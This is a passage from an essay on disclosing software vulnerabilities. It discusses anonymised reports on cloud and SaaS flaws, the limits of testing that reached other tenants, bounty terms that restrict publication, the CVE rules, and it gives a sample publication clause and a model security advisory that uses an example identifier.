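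When providers were slow or hostile, SemiAnalysis gave the details to the providers' current and prospective customers and to their investors. That seems to have got the problems fixed, but an investor could learn about a leak before a customer whose data was in it, and such customers should hear first.

Keeping a product anonymous harms its customers even more when the flaw exposes passwords. mdpsec (2026) published a report on an unnamed business SaaS product in which any paying customer could submit another customer's encrypted password and get the readable version back. The theft wouldn't show up in the vendor's audit logs. Customers should replace those passwords, but only the vendor can tell them to. If the vendor has fixed the flaw without telling anyone, the researcher should name the product.

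#### Questions about the tests

The providers supplied the clusters for testing, so the testers had some permission. But SemiAnalysis moved from basic software checks to full security audits during the project, and its article doesn't explain whether each provider agreed to the change. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud with a paid bounty. The others offer at most a contact address, so most had no published rules to determine whether the audits were allowed.

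The other tenants hadn't agreed to the testing. It was good practice to run code only between tenants set up for the purpose and, at one provider, to stop after a single query returned 532 machine names. Using the dashboard key to query every tenant's measurements went further than was needed to prove the flaw, and rules like Microsoft's would have forbidden it.

The article also leaves open whether the testers deleted what they collected, whether any of it went into the AI models they used, and whether the providers told the tenants. Researchers should answer those questions when they publish a report like this, even if they name nobody.

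### When a bounty buys silence

A researcher who accepts a bounty often agrees to let the vendor control publication. Writer's rules extend that control even to resolved flaws, and OpenAI at first let Uzonyi mention only the report and the award. A vendor may reasonably want this control while a flaw is open or customers are still replacing keys. It also pays for the work and may fear that a researcher's account will contain mistakes or customers' data.

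These are good reasons for a vendor to read a draft, but not to block it forever. If the researcher can never publish, customers can learn of the flaw only from the vendor, which has the most to lose by telling them. Researchers who stay silent aren't always paid, either. Nanos and colleagues report that the chip maker AMD held a researcher to a 124-day embargo and refused to pay $10,000 after retroactively narrowing its bounty rules.

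Under the August 2026 CVE rules, a CNA must offer a way to request an identifier that isn't subject to terms restricting the steps needed to assign it and publish the record. A vendor that accepts requests only through a bounty with such terms gives up its first chance to assign the identifier, and the researcher can go to another CNA.

This doesn't cancel a contract the researcher has already accepted, and it doesn't affect vendors that aren't CNAs. A researcher who cares about publication should therefore read the terms before submitting anything, and may have to choose between the payment and the right to publish. A fairer clause would read:

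```text
You may publish your own account 30 days after we close the flaw,
or 90 days after your report, whichever comes first. If the flaw is
still open, leave out the working attack. Send us a draft a week
ahead. We may correct errors and ask you to remove customers' data,
but we may not refuse publication.
```

### A model advisory

The vendor of the document service could publish this if it received the report on December 1, added the missing tenant check on December 2, and kept access logs for 30 days. The CVE Program reserves numbers beginning with CVE-1900 for examples.

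```text
Title:        Customers could read other customers' documents
Identifier:   CVE-1900-4812
Product:      Document service (hosted only)
Published:    9 December 2026
Exposed:      3 August 2026, 10:15 UTC, to 2 December 2026, 16:40 UTC
Reachable:    The full text of any stored document. Anyone with an
              account could open it by changing the document number.
              They could not edit or delete it.
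Customers:    4,210, all those with a stored document.
Cause:        A database query did not check who owned the document.
Exploitation: We searched access logs for 1 November to 2 December
              for customers opening documents they did not own and
              had not been given access to. We found only the
              researcher's test, which used the researcher's own
              accounts. We have no logs for 3 August to 31 October
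              and cannot rule out access then.
Notified:     All 4,210 customers, by email, by 9 December.
What to do:   Replace any password or key kept in a document. Check
              whether your contracts or privacy law require you to
              tell anyone. Ask us for a list of your documents that
              were exposed.
Credit:       A. Researcher, who reported this on 1 December.
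Changes:      None so far.
```

**Dates of exposure.** If the vendor doesn't know when the exposure started, it should give the earliest possible date and label it as such.

The vendor should name the kinds of data that could be reached and the action that exposed them. For an AI product, it should also name the model, feature and access route, and say whether prompts, uploaded files or answers were at risk. "Increased errors", the wording in Cloudflare's status notice, is too vague.

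The advisory should describe what the vendor looked for when it checked for exploitation, and repeat the log dates and gaps from its notice to customers. A bare "No", as in the Copilot record, gives only the result of the search. The vendor should disclose the gaps even though its lawyers may object that admitting to missing logs invites claims. A customer who later finds a leaked contract will ask about those dates anyway, and an earlier assurance that nobody had used the flaw would then look much worse than the admission.

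The advisory should say how many customers were notified, so that outsiders can judge the scale and customers who got no email can tell whether to worry. It shouldn't name the exposed customers, since each can get its own list of documents privately.

**Credit.** The CVE rules keep names out of a record's description but provide a separate field for them. The vendor should ask how the researcher wants to appear, since some prefer a pseudonym or no mention. If an AI model found the flaw, the vendor can name it, as Anthropic's Supabase entry does with Claude, along with the people who checked the finding.

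Customers don't need to do anything for the repair, but they usually need to respond to the exposure, and the public record should say how. If no action is required for either, the vendor should explain why, for example because the exposed data was already public.

After publication, an investigation may find that the exposure began earlier or that there was a second route to the data. The vendor should add each correction with its date and leave the old text visible, so that customers who acted on the first version can see what to check again. The CVE rules require vendors that are CNAs to publish such information where anyone can read it without logging in. Other vendors should do the same, because former customers whose documents were exposed may no longer have an account.
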